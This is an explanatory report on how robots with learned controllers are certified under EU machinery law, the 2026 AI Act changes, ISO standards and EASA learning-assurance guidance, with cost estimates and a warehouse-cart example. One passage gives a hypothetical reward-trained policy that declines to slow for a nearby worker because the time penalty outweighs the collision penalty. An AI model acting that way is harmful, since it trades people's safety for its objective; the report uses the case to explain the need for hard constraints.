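# Certifying robots that learn: can constraint-aware training reduce the cost?

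## What does certifying a robot involve, and where do the costs arise?

Robot certification is the formal decision that a robot meets its safety requirements. The maker, an independent body or a public authority makes this decision, depending on the machine and the law that applies to it. The evidence consists of an account of what could go wrong, a design that deals with it, and tests of whether the design works. Engineers developed this practice for machines whose behaviour was written in wiring or program code. Some robots now get part of their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts a neural network until the robot performs well. Nobody writes the rule that the robot then follows, so the evidence is hard to produce, and each new round of training can put it out of date.

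The certification burden is the money, time and expert work needed to produce and assess this evidence, including repeating that work after changes. Some researchers hope to reduce it with constraint-aware learning, which covers training methods that treat safety limits as constraints and not only as one aim among several. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the burden consists of, because a training method can reduce only the parts related to training.

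### A conventional robot, step by step

Consider a cart that moves goods around a warehouse where people also walk. Call its distance to the nearest person d and its speed v. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which for this cart is v²/4. With a margin of 0.3 m on top, the cart must at all times keep

d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3.

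That means 0.55 m at 1 m/s, 0.86 m at 1.5 m/s and 1.3 m at 2 m/s. Suppose first that engineers program the cart's speed controller by hand.

Their first job is a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways the cart could hurt someone, with a judgement of how badly and how often. The cart could run into a person, or its load could slide off during a hard stop, which is a reason to brake more gently. The analysis also has to specify the operating domain, which is the range of floors, slopes, loads and lighting the cart is designed for. On a wet floor the brakes may not deliver 2 m/s², in which case the formula can't be relied on to protect people.

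According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) of the EU machinery rules, the maker's risk assessment determines which legal safety requirements apply to a machine. The law states those requirements as goals and leaves the technical solution open. Most makers use harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a maker follows one, the authorities presume the product meets the requirements that the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The Commission counted 1,112 such standards for machinery.

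The hazards determine the robot's safety functions, which are those whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. For the cart, the relevant one here is slowing or stopping in time when a person comes near. Route planning is not a safety function, because its failure won't hurt anyone as long as the stopping works.

How rarely a safety function may fail depends on how serious the failure would be. In aviation, engineers rate the consequences of a software failure from "catastrophic" to "no effect". The rating sets an assurance level from A, which requires the most evidence, to E. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes this system, which is set out in the guidance document DO-178C. Machinery standards grade safety functions in a similar way.

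Then the engineers must produce design evidence. According to Mobility Engineering, DO-178C requires them to be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement that justifies it, throughout the software's life. This is almost trivial for the cart with hand-written code, because a single line compares d with v²/4 + 0.3 and applies the brakes if d is too small. A reviewer can check that line against the formula and confirm that nothing else in the program overrides it.

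The engineers also test the cart, both empty and fully loaded. They drive it at a dummy and measure the stopping distance, then unplug a sensor and check whether the cart halts. They may organize the whole file into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cart is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

Who assesses the file depends on the product. For most machinery in the EU, the maker does so without an outside assessor, running an internal check, declaring conformity and putting the CE mark on the product before sale. The European Commission put self-assessment at about 90 per cent of all conformity assessments under the older machinery rules, and EUROGIP (2017), a French occupational-safety organisation, gave 88 per cent. For higher-risk types of machine, the pre-sale assessment may involve a notified body, an independent organisation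 designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on machinery would have made this compulsory for all high-risk types, including machines in which AI ensures a safety function. In civil aviation, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR explains, software counts as airworthy only after a certification authority has certified the aircraft, so agreement between developer and customer is not enough.

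Certification work continues after approval because products change. The European Commission interpreted the machinery rules as requiring a new conformity assessment when a software update changes the machine's behaviour in a way that affects compliance, but not for routine updates that leave its behaviour unchanged. Under the 2021 proposal, anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

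### What training takes away

A learned controller, or policy, could replace the hand-written speed controller. It maps what the robot senses to what it does and is usually a neural network, with training setting the numbers inside it (the weights). The policy can learn by imitating recorded examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, mostly in simulation.

At each time step the policy receives the state, here d and v, and puts out an action, here a command to accelerate or brake. The simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, training looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected total

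J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The algorithm tries varied actions, compares the reward that followed with the reward it had predicted, and shifts the weights so that the better actions become more likely. It may repeat this millions of times.

The designer has to express every requirement through the reward. Say the cart loses one point for every second a delivery takes and ten points each time it comes too close to a person. If slowing down for a worker would add twelve seconds, the policy with the highest reward does not slow down. The penalty discourages violations but does not forbid them, and constraints in training are an attempt to do so. Mehr's project *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*, funded by the US National Science Foundation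 from 2026 to 2028, starts from the same difficulty. According to its grant abstract, reinforcement learning typically gives no guarantee of safety, and checking afterwards that a learned controller never breaks a constraint is hard because the controller is a black box. Grant applicants have an incentive to stress how hard their problem is, but the cart example supports the point about safety guarantees.

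A small network for the cart, with two inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, has 4,417 weights. None of them represents the 0.3 m or the braking rate. The safe-distance requirement can be traced only to the network as a whole, which also traces back to every other requirement, so a reviewer learns nothing from traceability in the DO-178C sense. The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds, and the same code would run a network that drove the cart into people.

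Standards also help less with robots that learn. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour, dependence on data and change over the life cycle among the reasons why AI is hard to standardise. If no suitable standard covers part of a machine, the maker loses the presumption of conformity for that part and has to show from scratch that it meets the requirements.

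Certification depends heavily on whether the controller keeps learning after sale. A frozen controller, like the cart's, has fixed weights, so the network in the customer's warehouse is identical to the one the engineers tested. If the maker retrains it, the result is a new version that goes through change control like any other update. A controller that keeps learning in use becomes less like the one that was tested, and two carts that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a month later. The European Commission took the strict view that the maker of such a machine must either foresee in the first risk assessment, or somehow limit, everything that later learning could do over the machine's whole life, and that any learning phase that affects safety should take place under the maker's supervision. This is hard to do for a network that nobody can interpret.

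### Where the money goes

The cost of certifying a robot comes from specifying the requirements, producing the evidence, paying for outside assessment, and repeating work after changes. Published figures seldom separate these costs, and nearly all come from sources with an interest in the result.

By May 2026, EU negotiators had agreed to spare machinery makers a second conformity assessment under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to DIGITALEUROPE's press release *AI omnibus* (2026), this removes up to €600,000 of duplicated costs in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that had campaigned for the change.

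DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a March letter that dozens of other industry associations also signed, gives two cost estimates and itemises the second. The first, from the European Commission, is up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The second is €600,000, which covers compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, outside certification at more than €200,000, and 10 to 20 per cent of management's time. The letter does not show how these items add up to €600,000. Staff and certification come to roughly €300,000, so either management's time would have to be worth as much again, or the association added the items to the Commission's €319,000.

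The cost items come from interviews with 23 organisations that build AI applications, reported in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025). Most of the standards in question were still drafts at the time. The staff costs are what AI providers expected to spend. The €200,000 for certification is one medical technology company's estimate, and some legal technology firms put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000. No robot maker supplied a figure. The interviews also covered the cost of complying with the AI Act, not just the part that duplicates work under the machinery rules. The authors have interests of their own. Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, Ebel works there, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst.

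The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that argues the industry's case, applies a cost range of €320,000 to €600,000 to a company with 50 workers, or up to €12,000 per worker. The €600,000 figure may be defensible as a high guess at what a small AI company might face, but it is a weak guide to what the cart costs to certify. It also consists largely of costs that the training algorithm does not affect, such as a compliance officer's salary.

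Specifying the requirements gets the least attention of the four parts, and no source gives its cost separately. It takes expert time, as the cart example shows. The formula above is right for a person who stands still. But a cart moving at 1.5 m/s takes 0.75 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 0.75 m, more than twice the 0.3 m margin. The manufacturer would have to notice this, choose and justify a walking speed, and add a term for it to the formula. Where no standard gives such numbers, the work can stall entirely. A French maker of autonomous farm robots told the European Commission that it could not put its product on the market because it did not know how to make it compliant, so it had supplied only a few prototypes. A manufacturing firm told Kilian and colleagues that it could document its development process clearly enough but did not know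 which methods of validating its AI system's performance would be acceptable.

Some averages are available for the cost of producing evidence. Manufacturers reported what their last conformity assessment had cost in an earlier evaluation of the machinery rules, and the European Commission repeats the results. Self-assessment took an average of 1,393 days and €105,000 in other costs, while an EC-type examination, in which a notified body examines the design, took 33 days and €275,000 in other costs. If the days are staff days, self-assessment is more expensive once a day of work costs more than €125, yet industry defends it as the affordable option. The firms that assessed themselves may have counted design and testing work that the others left out, or a few very large projects may have raised the average. The comparison between the two routes is therefore not very reliable, but it seems plausible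 that many firms spend more on in-house labour than on the assessor's invoice.

Aviation prices the same kind of work by the line of code. Synopsys, which sells software analysis tools, gives a typical range of $25 to $100 per line for DO-178 certification, or $2.5 million to $10 million for a program of 100,000 lines. Synopsys benefits from quoting a high figure, but the order of magnitude shows what thorough traceability costs. Pricing by the line doesn't work for a learned controller, because its behavior depends on the network's weights. The code that runs the cart's network might take 200 lines, which would cost $5,000 to $20,000 to certify at these rates, without establishing anything about how the cart behaves. The expense would instead come from certifying the weights, and there is no going rate for that.

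Lobbying has been fiercest over outside assessment. The European Commission estimated a one-off cost of €25,000 or more for each new type of product. It put the total cost of ending self-assessment for high-risk machines at about €203 million, or €2,467 per company, but that average covers all 82,239 companies in the sector, while only a tenth of assessments would have changed. Divided among a tenth of the companies, the total comes to nearly €25,000 each. Orgalim's *Machinery Proposal* (2021), a protest by the association of Europe's technology industries, objected to a Commission estimate of 1 per cent of the machine's price. Its own range for a type certification, €10,000 to €40,000 in some sectors, includes the Commission's €25,000, so the two sides hardly disagree about the fee. Their dispute is over the additional burdens, which Orgalim put at a delay of 10 to 15 weeks or more and,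 for makers of tailor-made equipment, a cost of 5 to 40 per cent of the product's value.

It is unclear whether the fee buys safety. In the earlier evaluation, 83 per cent of respondents considered the rules effective at protecting users when makers of high-risk machines checked their own products, and 94 per cent when a notified body examined the type. These figures are opinions about safety rather than measurements of it. Orgalim pointed out that no data show more accidents with self-certified machines, and SBS (2024), which represents small businesses in standard-setting, cited the Commission's own sources as saying that the choice of route makes no tangible difference to safety. Both organisations represent firms that would pay the fee, while notified bodies stood to gain the €203 million as turnover. The European Commission gave no separate estimate for AI systems that perform safety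 functions. It believed that none were yet on the market, called the cost hard to estimate, and expected it to be much lower than the cost of developing such a system.

A learned controller differs most from an ordinary machine in the last part, repetition. Sophos News (2017) reported that changing one line of code in a piece of avionics equipment costs $1 million and takes a year. The figure comes from Robert Hickey, whom Schneier's *Remote Hack of a Boeing 757* identifies as an aviation program manager at the US Department of Homeland Security. Hickey was explaining why airlines leave security flaws unrepaired. He gave no breakdown, so the figure is anecdotal and may be rounded up. Even a tenth of it would be a thousand times the top of the Synopsys range for a line of new code. The cost of a change depends little on its size, because the maker must show again that the rest of the system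 still works.

Regulators allow some reuse between certifications. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), allows a company to reuse an established development process for new software if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software for a certified product at the same or a higher assurance level. Confidence in the process carries over, but the new software still needs its own evidence.

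Retraining in effect replaces every line of code at once, because all 4,417 of the cart's weights may change even if the maker only wanted smoother cornering. If each new version counted as a new type, a maker that retrained every quarter would pay a notified body about €100,000 a year at the Commission's rate. At Orgalim's figure of 10 to 15 weeks per round, the four assessments would take 40 to 60 weeks. At the upper end of that range, the next version would be ready before the previous one was certified.

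## Which laws and standards apply to a robot with a learned controller?

From 20 January 2027, the main EU law for a robot like the warehouse cart will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most industrial, mobile and legged robots. It excludes aircraft, which have their own rules, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Many of the robots researchers use to test new training methods therefore never have to meet it, but a company that wants to sell such a robot must comply.

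### Which learned controllers need a notified body

The Regulation lets makers assess most machines themselves and lists the exceptions in Annex I. For products in Part A, the maker must use a notified body. For products in Part B, such as certain circular saws, the maker can still do the assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Part A has six categories, and two of them concern machine learning:

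- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions;
- machinery with a built-in system of this kind, if nobody has placed that system on the market separately.

A safety component is a part, possibly just software, that is meant to protect people, is sold separately, and is not needed for the machine to run. If the learning system is built into the machine, the notified body assesses only that system. If a notified body has already assessed a component, a maker that buys it does not need a second assessment just to install it.

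Both categories cover only learning that ensures a safety function. A learned route planner on the cart is outside both, however opaque it is. A learned speed controller is covered if it counts as "self-evolving" and the cart relies on it to stop for people. If the cart relies on a conventional laser scanner and a hand-written stop routine instead, the learned controller probably isn't covered. This gives makers a strong incentive to keep learning out of safety functions.

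A maker with a Part A product can choose among three procedures. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a slide deck by a policy officer of the German machinery association VDMA, quotes them from the Regulation. The notified body can examine the design as a type, after which the maker checks that production matches it. The notified body can instead assess the maker's full quality assurance system, or verify each machine individually. The quality assurance route looks the most promising for a firm that retrains often, because the assessment covers how the firm works and not only one set of weights. The amount of repeat work it saves depends on the rules for later changes.

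The European Commission can move the learning categories out of Part A by delegated act, a law it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements or the existing methods of assessing its risks are uncertain. Both grounds apply to machine learning today, but better methods could remove them. If constraint-aware learning became mature enough to write into a standard, the Commission could move the categories to Part B, where makers who followed the standard could assess their own machines. They would save the notified body's fee but would still have to produce the evidence.

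### A constraint written into law

Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which apply whether or not a notified body is involved. Point 1.2.1 deals with control systems. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour or logic and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Suppose x(t) is the position of the machine at time t, and M is the movement space that the maker has defined. The part of the rule about space then amounts to

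x(t) ∈ M at every time t.

This is a constraint rather than a penalty, because nothing the robot gains outside M can make up for leaving it. For the cart, M might be the warehouse aisles, excluding the loading dock. At 2 m/s the cart needs 1 m to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1 m before the edge of the dock.

The rule does not mention people, so a cart that hits a worker in a permitted aisle has still stayed within its movement space. Protection against such collisions comes from the maker's own risk assessment and from other parts of point 1.2.1, under which neither faults nor errors in the control logic may lead to hazardous situations. The "defined task" is much harder to express as a set of permitted states than a floor plan is.

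The law also attaches no probability to the rule. A strict reader would conclude that a single excursion in the machine's lifetime is a breach, but a general principle at the start of Annex III softens all of its requirements. Where the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker must come as close to it as possible. The Regulation gives no number for how much evidence is enough, so somebody still has to decide.

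Several other requirements in point 1.2.1 affect learned controllers:

- The maker's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, including during a learning phase.
- Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
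- A log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must remain available for five years.
- It must be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine in order to keep it safe.

Under the limits on the learning phase, a cart could learn faster routes in a customer's warehouse but could not reduce its 0.3 m margin. The rule on movement space is also broader than the Annex I categories in one respect, because it does not mention safety functions. A route planner that keeps learning would not need a notified body, but it would still have to keep the cart within its permitted space, for example by keeping it out of the loading dock.

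### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most of these provisions depend on the term "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Most machine learning models in use have fixed weights, so the Annex I categories matter very little unless such models count as self-evolving.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that the phrase refers to what a system can do, regardless of when it learned. On this reading, a frozen network is covered because it reacts to situations that nobody programmed it for, and that behaviour evolved during training. Intertek expressly includes reinforcement learning systems that stopped learning before sale. It appeals to expert interpretations without naming any. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, Intertek's shorter version of the same argument, ends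 with links to the company's AI and machinery services.

Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing recital 55 of the Regulation to place fully trained AI outside the categories. The presentation comes from the Austrian metal technology industry, whose firms would pay for the assessments. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no obligations of their own.

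Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but it is unclear whether this includes a frozen network. Such a network arguably meets the first condition, since its weights can no longer change. It is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed the function it executes. Gorenflos López placed the exempt software at one extreme and software that learns and performs open-ended functions at the other, and noted that many gradations between them are conceivable.

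Other passages support the narrow reading. According to the general principles of Annex III, the risk assessment must cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle that the maker can foresee when it sells the machine. This refers to future change, which a frozen network will not undergo. The drafting history also supports the narrow reading, though less clearly. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered machines in which AI ensures a safety function, while the final text covers only self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The legislators may have wanted to exempt frozen networks, but they may just as well have wanted to exempt AI that consists of hand-written rules.

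The purpose of the categories supports Intertek's reading. In recital 54, the European Union says it requires outside assessment because such systems are dependent on data, opaque, autonomous and connected. Fixing the cart's 4,417 weights after training makes them no easier to interpret and no less dependent on the training data. Under the narrow reading, a maker could use an uninterpretable network to make a robot stop for people and then do its own assessment, unless another category applied. The explicit rule on movement space uses the same phrase as the categories, so it would not apply to that network either.

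On balance, the wording seems to favour the narrow reading, but the purpose seems to favour the broad one. A maker that wants to be safe should budget for a notified body until there is an authoritative answer, which may take a while. idw, a German science news service, carried a text in which many experts asked for the phrase to be clarified, and according to VDMA's slides, the Commission's forthcoming guide will only "perhaps" clarify it.

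The Commission's expert group on machinery approved four chapters of the guide on 5 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a vendor of compliance software that describes the position in November 2026. These cover protection against corruption of software and data, seating and restraint systems, vibrations, and overhead power lines. The draft on AI safety functions had not yet won full approval within the editorial group, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. Even the finished guide won't be binding. The Commission explained in April 2025 that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

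For some products, the dispute makes little practical difference at the moment. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, without mentioning machine learning, so a camera sold for this purpose with a frozen network is on the list under either reading. The manufacturer may assess the camera itself only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Those standards do not yet exist for AI, so the camera needs a notified body. At the same meeting, an industry representative asked whether products could be exempted from outside assessment if the standards were late, and the European Commission replied that this was not legally possible. The status of a braking policy built into the cart is still unresolved.

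### The 2026 change to the AI Act

Until July 2026, a robot maker also had to prepare for the high-risk rules of the AI Act. These rules apply to AI in machinery if the AI serves as a safety component and machinery law prescribes third-party assessment for the product, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The document comes from Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies. A product meets the second condition even if its maker can avoid the assessment by following standards. Whether a learned controller is high-risk AI therefore depends partly on the meaning of "self-evolving". Features that only improve performance or convenience are not high-risk, and the UK government expected relatively few current products to meet both conditions.

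Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, kept this classification but changed which law imposes the obligations on the maker. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to those under Section B laws. For machinery, the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

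The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect for products that remain in Section A. If the Commission is on time, machinery makers will have the same deadline as makers of those products. From January 2027 until August 2028, the Machinery Regulation applies without the added AI requirements. Makers can meanwhile use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity, but those standards are late. In September 2025, Gorenflos López noted that most of them were due in the second half of 2026 and expected most to be delayed by at least another 12 months.

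Industry's main argument for the change was that requirements were duplicated. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous anti-collision system, whose maker might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine under machinery law. Businesses at two UK government roundtables in Belfast raised the same concern about complying with several regimes at once. The complaint is reasonable, but the overlap may have been smaller than industry suggested. In a recital of the 2026 regulation itself, the European Union described the AI Act as complementing product laws without duplicating them, and pointed to provisions that let firms include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management.

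Trade unions objected to the change, and the text gives workers some grounds to object. The AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI. According to the VDMA summary, these include assigning trained staff to oversee the system and informing employees before it is used at their workplace. The delegated acts do not have to reflect the article containing these duties, and the Machinery Regulation applies mainly to makers and sellers. The AI-specific duties therefore do not carry over automatically, though employers still have general duties under workplace safety law.

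According to the Department for the Economy, the Commission's original proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, and it expects the effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The change affects the certification burden mostly by removing a second procedure, which is the source of the disputed savings claimed by DIGITALEUROPE. A different law will require the evidence about data, robustness and monitoring again in 2028.

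### Standards that a certifier could use

The law sets goals, so certifiers look to standards for the detail. In January 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the new Regulation, including for AI-powered safety features. When the expert group met that April, the CEN-CENELEC representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested this might be because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

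By April 2026, the standards bodies had nearly finished checking around 670 existing standards against the new law, the European Commission reported in the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A maker could then follow one of these standards in full and still have to justify the learned part of its robot separately. Certificates under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but some products will need a supplementary certificate for the AI requirements.

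A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives a presumption of conformity with EU law only after the Commission has cited its European version in the EU's Official Journal. ISO standards do not always match EU law. At the April 2026 meeting, France argued that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery risk assessment, allows alternatives to physical guards that the Regulation does not. This could matter for a robot that has no fence and relies on stopping when it detects a person.

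The central standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published new editions of its two parts in 2025, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. They describe the safety functions in more detail than the 2011 editions and now include force and pressure limits for robots that may touch people. A driverless cart falls mainly under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Both standards are written on the assumption that engineers can specify in advance what a safety function should do. Engineers can do this for the stopping rule, but not for whatever else a network has learned.

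ISO 13849 covers how reliable a safety function has to be (the current edition of its first part dates from 2023). It grades the safety-related parts of a control system from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A cart that runs 4,000 hours a year would have such a failure less than once in 250 years.

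These rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. If the cart's network brakes too late on a dusty floor, the hardware has not failed, because it computed the network's output correctly. ISO 13849 treats such mistakes as systematic faults and tries to prevent them through specification, review and testing of the software. A reviewer can't apply much of that to the network's 4,417 numbers, so a learned controller could run on level d hardware and still be unsafe.

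Robots that balance raise a further problem because they fall over when the power is cut. Under the European Union's general rule, a machine's actuators must lose their energy supply once it has stopped. The Regulation allows the power to stay on if the control system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A two-legged robot's balance controller must therefore keep working after the stop command. If that controller is a neural network, it may well be ensuring a safety function, and the maker would again have to consider the Annex I categories. ISO 25785-1, still an early draft in 2025, is intended to cover legged and wheeled industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability.

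Outside factories, the relevant standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and devices that help people walk. The revision extends it to service robots in general, so it is relevant to cleaning and delivery robots that share space with the public.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, also in draft in 2025, is the document most relevant to learned safety functions. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that sorts AI technology into three groups by how well existing functional safety methods fit it. Existing standards are enough for the first group, the second needs additional methods to show the required properties, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The cart's network would belong to the second group at best. Constraint-aware learning could help if it supplied additional methods that assessors accept. As a technical specification,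 TS 22440 has a lower status than a full international standard, and it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity in the EU.

### The United States

US federal law has no counterpart to the CE marking of industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots and does not approve them before sale. Its general rules on machine guarding and on cutting power during maintenance apply to robots. The 1970 law that created OSHA also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

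The main technical reference is ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, updated in 2025. It is voluntary, but OSHA can cite such a standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, and customers can require it in purchase contracts. An American maker could therefore sell the cart with a learned braking controller without an outside assessment, but the employer using it would be accountable to OSHA if it injured someone.

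## What evidence about the training do certifiers ask for?

Machinery law sets goals for a robot with a learned controller, but it does not yet specify what the maker should document about the training. Aviation authorities have gone further, because the usual checks on finished software tell them little about a neural network. One such check, structural coverage, measures how much of a program the tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test, such as driving the warehouse cart once across an empty hall, can reach 100 per cent coverage.

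In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the EU agency EASA (2026) said that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. An assessor therefore has to examine how the maker produced the network as well as how well it performs.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA calls this learning assurance in its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The term covers all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, including on data it has never seen.

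The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA can require applicants to follow it in individual projects. It did so in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition, which is an extra requirement for designs that the existing rules did not foresee. Companies had proposed putting neural networks into aircraft systems, and the condition requires such applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper.

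Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA puts two Vs side by side to form a W. The first V covers training the network, and the second covers converting it into software that runs on board. The warehouse cart is simple enough to show what each step involves, although it is not an aircraft and does not have to go through this process.

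The applicant first writes down what the learned component must do, including its safety requirements. For the cart, the main safety requirement is d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3. Later design choices can add requirements that don't derive from the original list, and the applicant must report these to the engineers who assess safety. For example, if the cart's developers rounded all distances to the nearest 10 cm, the safety engineers would need to know, because rounding alone could use up 5 cm of the 0.3 m margin.

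The maker then describes the operating domain as a list of parameters with permitted ranges. A range may depend on another parameter, so the cart's top speed could be lower on a wet floor. EASA distinguishes between the domain of the whole system and that of the learned component, which can be narrower. A maker could offer the cart for wet and dry floors but train the network only for dry ones. Something other than the network would then have to control the cart on wet floors.

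Then the applicant collects data and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. The applicant must also show that the data cover the operating domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. For the cart, dividing distance, speed, load and floor grip into ten ranges each gives 10,000 boxes. Four more parameters with ten ranges each would raise this to 100 million. EASA concedes that judging completeness requires extensive expert work in most cases, so this step is likely to be expensive.

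The applicant documents the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, how the initial weights are chosen and the other training settings. The record must also include the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises, and explain how it relates to the performance the applicant will measure later. This part of the record would also include any constraint used in training. The applicant must also show that repeating the training gives similar results, and confirm that the system does not keep learning in operation.

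EASA also asks for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate in development and in operation. One bound it cites, from statistical learning theory, is

gap < √[(h·ln(2N/h) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and h measures how complicated the patterns are that this type of network can fit. Suppose h equals the cart network's 4,417 weights, which is probably too low. With a million examples and δ at 1 per cent, the bound is about 0.16, so the error rate in operation could be 16 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take roughly 550 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. The formula also assumes that the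 examples are independent, but in reinforcement learning each state depends on what the robot did just before.

After training, the applicant verifies the network on the test set and against each requirement. The tests must include noisy sensor readings, conditions at and beyond the edge of the operating domain, and "adversarial" inputs, which engineers choose to make the network fail. In 2024 EASA considered formal methods promising for this verification but limited to local evaluations. If the network falls short, the developers go back to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, presumably because the developers now know which cases to fix. If it does, they need a new one, and since EASA prefers real-world test data, a failed round can cost more than the extra computing time.

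The second V begins when the network is frozen. Engineers remove the parts used only in training, convert the network to a format the on-board computer can run, and may reduce the precision of its numbers. They must identify every change and confirm that the outputs stay within a stated tolerance. If a change affects behaviour, as removing some weights might, they must repeat the checks on the trained network. The resulting code falls under ordinary guidance such as AMC 20-115D. EASA said it would still have to develop specific hardware guidance for graphics processors, which often run neural networks.

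Finally, the applicant verifies the converted network with the same test set and compares its outputs with those of the original. This has to include tests on the hardware the network will run on, because small numerical differences can matter. If the cart's computer commanded 1.9 m/s² of braking where the trained network had commanded 2 m/s², a cart moving at 2 m/s would travel about 5 cm farther before stopping.

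Even if an applicant completed all of this, EASA would initially accept supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers, only up to assurance level C under Issue 02. This rules out the two most critical levels. EASA limited unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, to level D and left reinforcement learning to a later issue.

### Where reinforcement learning stands

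On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of the later issue, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 the person may be at a remote location or absent, which is how many robots would work.

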